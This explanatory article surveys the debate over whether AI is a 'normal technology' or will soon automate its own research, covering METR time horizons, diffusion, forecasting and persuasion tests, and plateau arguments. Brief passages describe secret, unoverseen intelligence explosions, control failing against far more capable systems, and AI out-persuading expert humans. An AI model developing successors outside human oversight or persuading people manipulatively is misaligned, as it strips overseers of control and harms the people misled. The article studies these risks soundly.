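# Will AI stay a normal technology or automate its own research? The debate, and the comparisons with spreadsheets and employees

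## What the two sides disagree about

Two forecasts have shaped public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2025. The slower forecast is that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people will stay in charge of it. The faster one is that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI within a few years, and progress will then speed up sharply.

The best-known statements of both forecasts appeared in April 2025. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Superintelligence means ability far beyond that of the best humans at nearly every mental task. Twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral student in computer science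 at Princeton, set out the slower forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy comes to use. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, rather than something like a new species. The word does not mean "minor". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lists some of what past technologies have made normal: speculative bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulators catch up. He also gives the other side's reply that cars changed the world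 but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

### Three questions in one

The debate involves three questions, and a person can answer each separately. People often combine them into a single choice between "plateau", in which AI stops improving, and "takeoff", in which its progress accelerates rapidly.

Will AI capability level off? A plateau, in this sense, is a levelling-off in what AI systems can do. Slow uptake of what they can already do is a different matter. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no internal model of the world and cannot plan, so that no amount of scaling will bring them to human level. He does not conclude that AI as a whole is stuck. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recount, he has proposed a different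 design and said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. (Sarma and his co-authors work at RAND, a policy research organisation, and had language models draft most of their text before checking and revising it.)

Much of the evidence against a plateau comes from a measure that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step jobs with little step-by-step instruction. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes.

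Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. She warns against taking the second number literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. By November 2026, her colleagues Kinniment, Shetty et al. (2026) were writing in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

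The technologist Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark needs tasks a machine can mark as passed or failed, so it favors tidier tasks than real work involves. This is a good reason to doubt that a twelve-hour horizon means a system can do twelve hours of any office job. It is weaker support for a plateau, since Naam too calls the systems' real-world abilities impressive.

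The two sides disagree about how close AI is to controlling the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, and about what would follow. Few people dispute that AI already helps with AI research, meaning the work on ideas, code, data, experiments and training that makes AI systems better. People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for both situations. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and by that definition it has already begun. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes there for himself, distinguishes AI controlling the development of its successors from the use of AI to improve AI, which he calls a longstanding practice in the field.

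In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. The new machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and writers now use the term for any AI-driven acceleration that achieves years of AI progress in months or less.

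Good's steps give a reason to expect better machines, but they leave open how long each round takes and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Noah Smith, an economics writer, says in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that the outcome depends on whether AI's skill at research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. In a 2025 survey reported in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The sample was small, and the experts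 said only that this could happen.

The two sides disagree about how quickly AI will change life outside the laboratories. This depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, along with the changes in organisation, law and habit that it requires. People who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Their opponents reply that signing up is easy, and that the test is whether firms rebuild their work around the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI system, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, even a successful loop of self-improvement would not be enough to change hospitals or courts quickly.

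### How the answers combine

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the faster forecast into similar parts: AI will soon automate most AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after that. He observes that each part combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. A sceptic can accept the direction but dispute the speed and scale, and Williams leans towards this view.

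| Who | Will AI capability level off? | Will AI systems take over AI research? | Will change outside the laboratories be fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, as Sarma and colleagues place him | Language models will fall short of human level; a new design could go further | Not with today's designs | Uncertain |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | Many tasks, with people still the bottleneck | No, it will take decades |
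| Williams | No | Probably, but later than enthusiasts expect | Large changes, arriving gradually |
| Noah Smith, of Noahpinion | No | Possibly, but it matters less than people think | Yes, in local bursts |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | No | Yes, within a few years | Yes, soon after |

Four of the five rows have the same answer in the first column, so the two camps that get most of the attention agree on whether AI will plateau. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some took it as support for the normal-technology view, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these people might not have fully understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, a new record on a test does not refute the thesis.

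Smith's view is the least familiar. He thinks that steady progress at the present rate will make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years, with or without an intelligence explosion. He suggests that a technology tends to transform an industry quickly once it is useful enough there to be worth buying, and he expects AI to do this in many industries.

Some researchers worry more about rapid progress inside the laboratories with little visible change outside than about any combination in the table. Sarma and colleagues explain that outsiders would then see little of what the systems could do until a company decided to release them.

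### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop attended by Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The participants looked for near-term predictions on which the two groups strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations with both groups, and he, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland revised it until all six could sign it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

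The agreement depends on how the signatories define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They mean something like "humans in the cloud", AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply.

Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, because automation before that point leaves gaps. When AI takes over one part of the research process, another part becomes the bottleneck, and the people who did the old task can move to a new one. Total progress speeds up, but not dramatically. The *AI 2027* side added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last stretch takes a long time.

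Both sides agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology. Such systems would by definition adapt to new tasks better than people, so the gaps that people had to fill, and that slowed things down, would be gone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

All the signatories expected AI systems to soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They thought this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability test in the technical reports on the leading models of 2025. According to Cotra, METR's software tasks were already close to that point by March 2026. But none of the signatories would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

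The statement's signatories also agree that if AI companies brought about an intelligence explosion, or anything like one, in secret, it would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because nobody outside could oversee it or coordinate a response. They want governments to watch for this, and they want the public to get information quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and control methods.

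The signatories all expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Williams reports that in 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and that an Anthropic mathematician working with the model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The second case may not count as independent because a mathematician was involved, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. Even so, the forecast now looks much more cautious than it did.

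The disagreements that remain after the statement are mostly about how and when strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no laboratory will build it by scaling up language models. They think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* treats present systems as forerunners of strong AGI and predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote it, signed the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

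Both sides accept that high test scores overstate AI's practical usefulness, but they disagree about how much. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests measure what their names suggest. The two sides also disagree, less prominently, about safety. Both regard alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and intentions, as unsolved. Only *AI 2027* treats solving it as essential for strong AGI, predicting that other means of control will fail against systems much more capable than people.

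Since then the gap has widened. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change in their forecast was a METR study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Narayanan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a note on Anthropic's own figures on automation. He expects that AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but that the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise, will stay with humans and set the pace.

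Few people who hear these forecasts will work through the arguments, so most compare AI to something they know from the office, usually a spreadsheet or an employee. The spreadsheet suits the slower forecast because it is a powerful tool that changed office work but does nothing until someone opens it. The employee suits the faster forecast, whose milestones already refer to staff a company could hire, copy or prefer to its current employees.

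## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology. They use the phrase to describe today's systems, predict how AI will develop in the foreseeable future, and recommend how people should treat it. They offer the prediction as a median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on a causal chain. A laboratory improves what AI can do, a company builds a product on the improvement, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change around it. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so they come only with the later steps, and a better model shortens only the first. In their later guide, they call this the core of the thesis and describe it as a very weak claim that many people already accept without having a name for it.

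Their other claim, that economic and social transformation will take decades, goes much further. A person could accept every step in the process and still expect it to take only six years. The case for decades therefore depends on evidence about how long each delay lasts.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their stages from the classic theory of how innovations spread. In slides for a World Bank conference talk, Narayanan gave each stage an example, a measure and one or more speed limits.

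| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people who have a tool with people who do not | Systems are capable before they are reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
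| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion.

The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, which makes invention look like the fastest stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more papers mean more new ideas. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. This has happened in AI, where researchers sidelined neural networks, the basis of all today's leading systems, for decades. Some knowledge also has to come from experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and societies will not let anyone scale those up quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis depends less on this speed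 limit than on the others, and they say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The main example for products is the self-driving car. A driving system can improve through much the same loop as AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. Better driving allows tests in more realistic conditions, the tests produce better data, and the data improve the driving. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last.

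In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Narayanan expects many valuable products to develop more like self-driving cars. Software can learn to handle unusual cases, he says, but it will often have to do so inside real organisations, on real tasks. He also distinguishes tasks by how serious a mistake would be. He found AI tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a shopping agent can make costly mistakes.

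Safety concerns also slow early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that a complex model can fail in ways its developers did not foresee. A tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. People are also slow to change their habits where mistakes are less dangerous. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

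For adaptation, the stage at which whole organisations change, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's central analogy is electrification. Electric motors were available in the 1880s, but the productivity gains did not come until the 1920s, after owners had physically redesigned their factories. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam's productivity gains also came late, only after 1830, and were smaller than people had believed. At first, too little of the economy used steam for it to raise overall productivity, and the full benefits required moving workers into factories.

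Some institutions barely adapt to new technology. American air traffic control still uses systems from the mid-20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already taken many of the easy gains, so the steps AI speeds up are often not the ones that limit how fast the work gets done. In law, faster case preparation may only lead both sides to prepare more.

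Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede a weakness in these comparisons. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, and a household in the 1990s had to save for a computer, but a new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people on devices they already own. They first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving faster as a cognitive bias, but later decided they were wrong. They now think that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster, because people have to keep deciding whether to use each new capability. Their view that the actual speedup is slight is a judgement that the history of electrification cannot test, because factories took time to rebuild.

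### Why high scores and high intelligence are not enough

Benchmarks measure the invention stage, and using them to judge the later stages leads to mistakes. Narayanan's example is the finding that AI can pass the bar exam. Lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, but the exam works as a test of people because those who pass usually have many other abilities the job requires. An AI system that passes may not have them. Benchmarks also reveal little about reliability, meaning how consistently a system does what it can do, which Narayanan's research group is trying to measure separately.

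Narayanan raises a harder case in radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than the bundle of tasks it contains.

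Narayanan and Kapoor's group has begun to favour long, realistic tasks that researchers study one at a time. These have problems too. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not released it, the code or the logs. Google also did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing code, although toy operating systems are common student projects. The group still thought the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. They concede a lot about capability here, but this does not conflict with their thesis, which concerns what happens after AI gains such capabilities.

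They also reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would be powerful because of its intelligence. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment. Humans owe much of their power to tools and knowledge accumulated over generations, while their brains have stayed much the same. AI is one of those tools, so better AI can increase what people can do as well as what machines can do.

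Narayanan applies this to the idea of an AI that is "superhuman at running companies". A company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and if every rival can rent the same AI, it gives none of them an edge, however capable it is. His conversation partner, Ajeya Cotra, replied that people might then be chief executives in name only, because companies whose managers overruled the AI would lose to companies whose managers followed it. Narayanan said the world was "definitely" heading towards companies that could not compete without AI, and compared this to trying to run a company today without the internet. The comparison does not quite answer her point, because the internet does not decide a company's strategy.

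This rests on Narayanan's thesis that most tasks are not like chess, where machines can far surpass people because the game is limited by computation. He thinks that for some tasks, such as writing, the task itself limits how well it can be done, and that others, such as medical research, depend on knowledge that nobody has yet.

### Why a new model should not change their view

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities keep rising rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change their view. Some readers took GPT-5 as evidence for their position, but the two saw it as a sign that OpenAI was working to make its product more usable, for example by automatically choosing the right model for each question. OpenAI was also sending engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on advice about pesticides.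 Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of work from a company that had found adoption harder than invention.

Although no new model would count against the normal technology thesis, Narayanan has named several things that would, all of them about how AI learns or what people let it do. One would be if training on games and simulations carried over well to messy, open-ended tasks, since AI could then skip much of the slow learning in the real world. He said it would be "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his mind about a lot if AI systems inside AI companies were rapidly gaining authority, running teams and moving large sums of money. Only the last of these would be hard for outsiders to see.

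### Setting self-improvement aside

The same reasoning explains why the essay contains so little about recursive self-improvement, which the faster forecast depends on. Hospital liability rules, drug trial timetables and customers' unwillingness to trust an agent with a credit card would all remain after a system had redesigned itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They also think the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and expect AI's share of AI development to grow gradually, with no single moment when the work becomes fully automated.

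In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This matters because if all the important limits were external, success at self-improvement would have no bearing on whether the thesis was true. So they are allowing that a good enough system might get around some of those limits, or that some of the limits are less external than they look. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

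### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six theses, including that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.

Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital had to buy a sepsis predictor, install it and train staff to use it, whereas a doctor can simply open a chatbot. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor generally reply that such figures combine very different uses, many of them as mundane as transcribing notes. Alexander's example of public tolerance is harder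 to dismiss. In 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and produce hours of abuse. The company took it down and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. That is good evidence that people will use unreliable AI for low-stakes purposes. It doesn't show that they will let it run an intensive care unit, where Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption is strongest.

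Alexander's most important point is that the users who matter most in his scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories are lightly regulated, expert at using AI and free to use their latest model immediately. When a company builds a research assistant for its own use, the four stages almost merge into one. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages still apply to hospitals and courts, but they offer little protection against a sudden change inside a laboratory. Alexander also argues that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to overcome the other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that a large enough advantage in intelligence brings power over institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

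Alexander also challenges the lesson they draw from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive does not inherently take two decades. He argues that the cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and he sees no reason to expect that gap to last. If he is right, the speed limit on products would loosen a great deal, but the speed limit on adaptation would loosen much less, since faster learning does not change licensing laws. He agrees with their prediction that automated research will increase gradually, but says that exponential growth is gradual too, so the increase could still be steep.

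Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point. They said that his reply mostly talked past them because it focused on questions they don't consider decisive. He treats self-improvement as the main question, but they think it changes little unless it can remove external limits. When the *AI 2027* writers ask them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They think the follow-up question, about 2035 or 2045, makes sense only within the other side's worldview.

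This is fair on one point. Alexander argued at length that there was no evolutionary pressure on the African savanna for humans to become as good as possible at forecasting or persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor had said explicitly that human ability does not depend mainly on biology. Another part of his reply concerns the same predictions and does not depend on biology. The best human forecasters of 1980 were professional pundits. They were followed by "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by their track records, and then by statistical methods for combining many people's forecasts. At each point an observer might have taken the current best for the limit of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed limit, and that better data, training and tools will keep raising what humans can do. Their prediction therefore compares AI with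 people who also keep improving, and it can be checked against the 2026 results.

### Cotra's objection

Cotra objects that Narayanan is asking how long AI will take to transform every sector, which depends on the most conservative users, while she is asking when the first dangerous consequence will occur anywhere, which depends on the least conservative. She worries most that companies will use AI almost entirely to improve AI, so that its effects on everyone else are small for a few years and then arrive together. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor point to would then be real, but it would give people false comfort. Narayanan agreed that this was a key point of disagreement. He predicts that the effects on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies.

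In another essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that their argument about slow economic effects rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attack and defence, and on what they call resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. Measures that build resilience include screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to find security flaws. They acknowledge that governments have so far done little of this, so a good part of their case for calm about misuse depends on policies that do not yet exist.

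### Testing the forecasting prediction

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They named two areas where they thought humans were already close to the best possible performance, one of which was forecasting. They predicted, without setting a date, that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those humans worked in teams with simple automated tools.

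In February 2026 the prediction looked safe. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The gap then closed quickly. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an evolving set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Out of hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

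These results do not yet meet the terms of the prediction. On ForecastBench, the AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans, so they have not outperformed them. The Cup result is a win, but luck as well as skill affects who wins a single contest with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. An open contest also differs from a match against trained teams, and the questions were not all geopolitical. The examples in *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, include limits on data centres, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. The human side comes closest to meeting the condition about tools, since top forecasters already use AI to find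 information.

The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that large amounts of computation do not give a decisive speed advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess. Telling the Future now describes speed as AI's main advantage, and an enormous one, though its writer thought a year earlier that AI could not compete. He says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to answer a single question. A human forecaster short of time relies on judgement instead of doing such research.

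Future forecasting results should distinguish the two sides' explanations. AI should catch up with human teams with tools and stay about level if those teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, and pull away if they are not. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, already describes AI as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions. Policymakers, however, most need to know how one event would change the chance of another, for example how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Although Alexander has a stake in the dispute, he also reports that the experts he spoke to thought AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

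### Testing the persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed in written conversation against ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships.

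The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised live for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. These experts were about as well trained and motivated as a researcher could arrange, so the result clearly contradicts the "trained humans" part of the prediction.

But the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Out-arguing an expert in a written conversation is very different from talking someone into handing their savings to a fraudster. The researchers found that AI did better mainly because it could quickly supply more information, which gives some reason to doubt that the advantage would carry over. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites related experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI persuaded voters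 by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Someone who is about to harm their own interests usually lacks relevant facts, and supplying accurate ones would tend to stop them. An AI trying to cause the harm would have to use false or selective information, whereas the persuasion in those experiments did not depend on deceiving people about their interests.

After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI whose replies were limited to human speed and length. Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as a sign that people are close to the limit of skill at persuasion, and that the AI's advantage lies in quantity. But a machine's advantage in chess also comes largely from speed, and no company or campaign that used AI to persuade people would limit it to human speed.

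## The case that AI capability will soon level off

The normal technology thesis allows for rapid improvement inside AI laboratories. Other sceptics expect that improvement to slow or stop, at least for the kind of system laboratories build today.

The people who expect AI capability to level off soon share little beyond that expectation. Yann LeCun thinks language models will stall and a different design will overtake them. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks each gain is becoming too expensive. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, thinks the missing abilities will come, but over about a decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. His warning could still prove right, but its timing is a good reason to ask each sceptic exactly what they expect to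 stop, and why.

### Text, computing power and money

A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Larger models learn more but need more text, and the supply of text grows far more slowly than laboratories' computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to take text from.

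Laboratories have since relied on a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The attempts become training data. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that such self-generated data may let developers overcome the shortage of good text relatively smoothly.

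Pre-training has not stopped working either. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, where lower is better. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and the latest models score below 0.8. (True perplexity cannot fall below 1, so OpenAI must be using a rescaled version.) The drop since GPT-4 is larger than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though it took more than three years. OpenAI was measuring its own models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not directly track the tasks people care about. Even so, the shortage of text has held up worst of the arguments for a plateau, since progress has continued despite any shortage.

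The argument from cost is stronger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, that spending on computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying the three gives a little over 11, which they round down to 10, so developers in effect have ten times as much computing power each year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, exponential growth in computing power produces only steady progress, and progress slows as soon as growth in any of the three factors slows.

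Spending is the most likely of the three factors to slow, since ten more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by about 9,500. If it stopped growing tomorrow and the other two factors kept growing at their current rates, effective computing power would still grow 4.5 times a year, and progress would continue at roughly 60% of its previous speed. That would be a marked slowdown, but far from a plateau. The slowdown could be worse in practice, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

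Ord adds a reason to think the recent pace is partly a one-off. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the cost of training, so laboratories could increase it tenfold several times without adding much to the total. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost several times. Ord also estimated from charts OpenAI had published that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning improved results as much as letting the finished model do ten times as much computing on each question. Longer thinking costs less to develop, but it adds to the cost of every answer. He expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

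Past progress cannot show whether AI capability will soon level off, because a one-off spurt looks like acceleration while it lasts. The best evidence against an early slowdown comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would cause a major slowdown over the next 12 months. They said they were not confident in this conclusion and that their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

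### Design, reliability and learning on the job

LeCun has supported his case against language models with a calculation. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The calculation assumes that every token has a small probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

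AI agents now finish software tasks that take people days, writing far more than 10,000 tokens, although this reasoning implies that such long tasks should be hopeless. The calculation is wrong about recovery, because an agent that runs its code and gets an error message can go back and fix the mistake. Software tasks hardly test the rest of LeCun's argument, that a system trained on text has no adequate model of the physical world. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036, and expects no clear winner by then among the alternatives to today's neural networks. If LeCun is right about language models and Brooks is right about the alternatives, progress could stall for a long time.

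Marcus has long held that neural networks do well on cases resembling their training data and fail unpredictably on others, so their average performance can rise while they remain unreliable. The discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes a practical example. A system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time is valuable to a researcher who checks every result and throws away the failures, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers and needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

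GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. METR assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Extending that curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. This extrapolation goes well beyond the range where the curve can be trusted, but it shows why a system that astonishes one user can seem useless to another who needs it to be more reliable.

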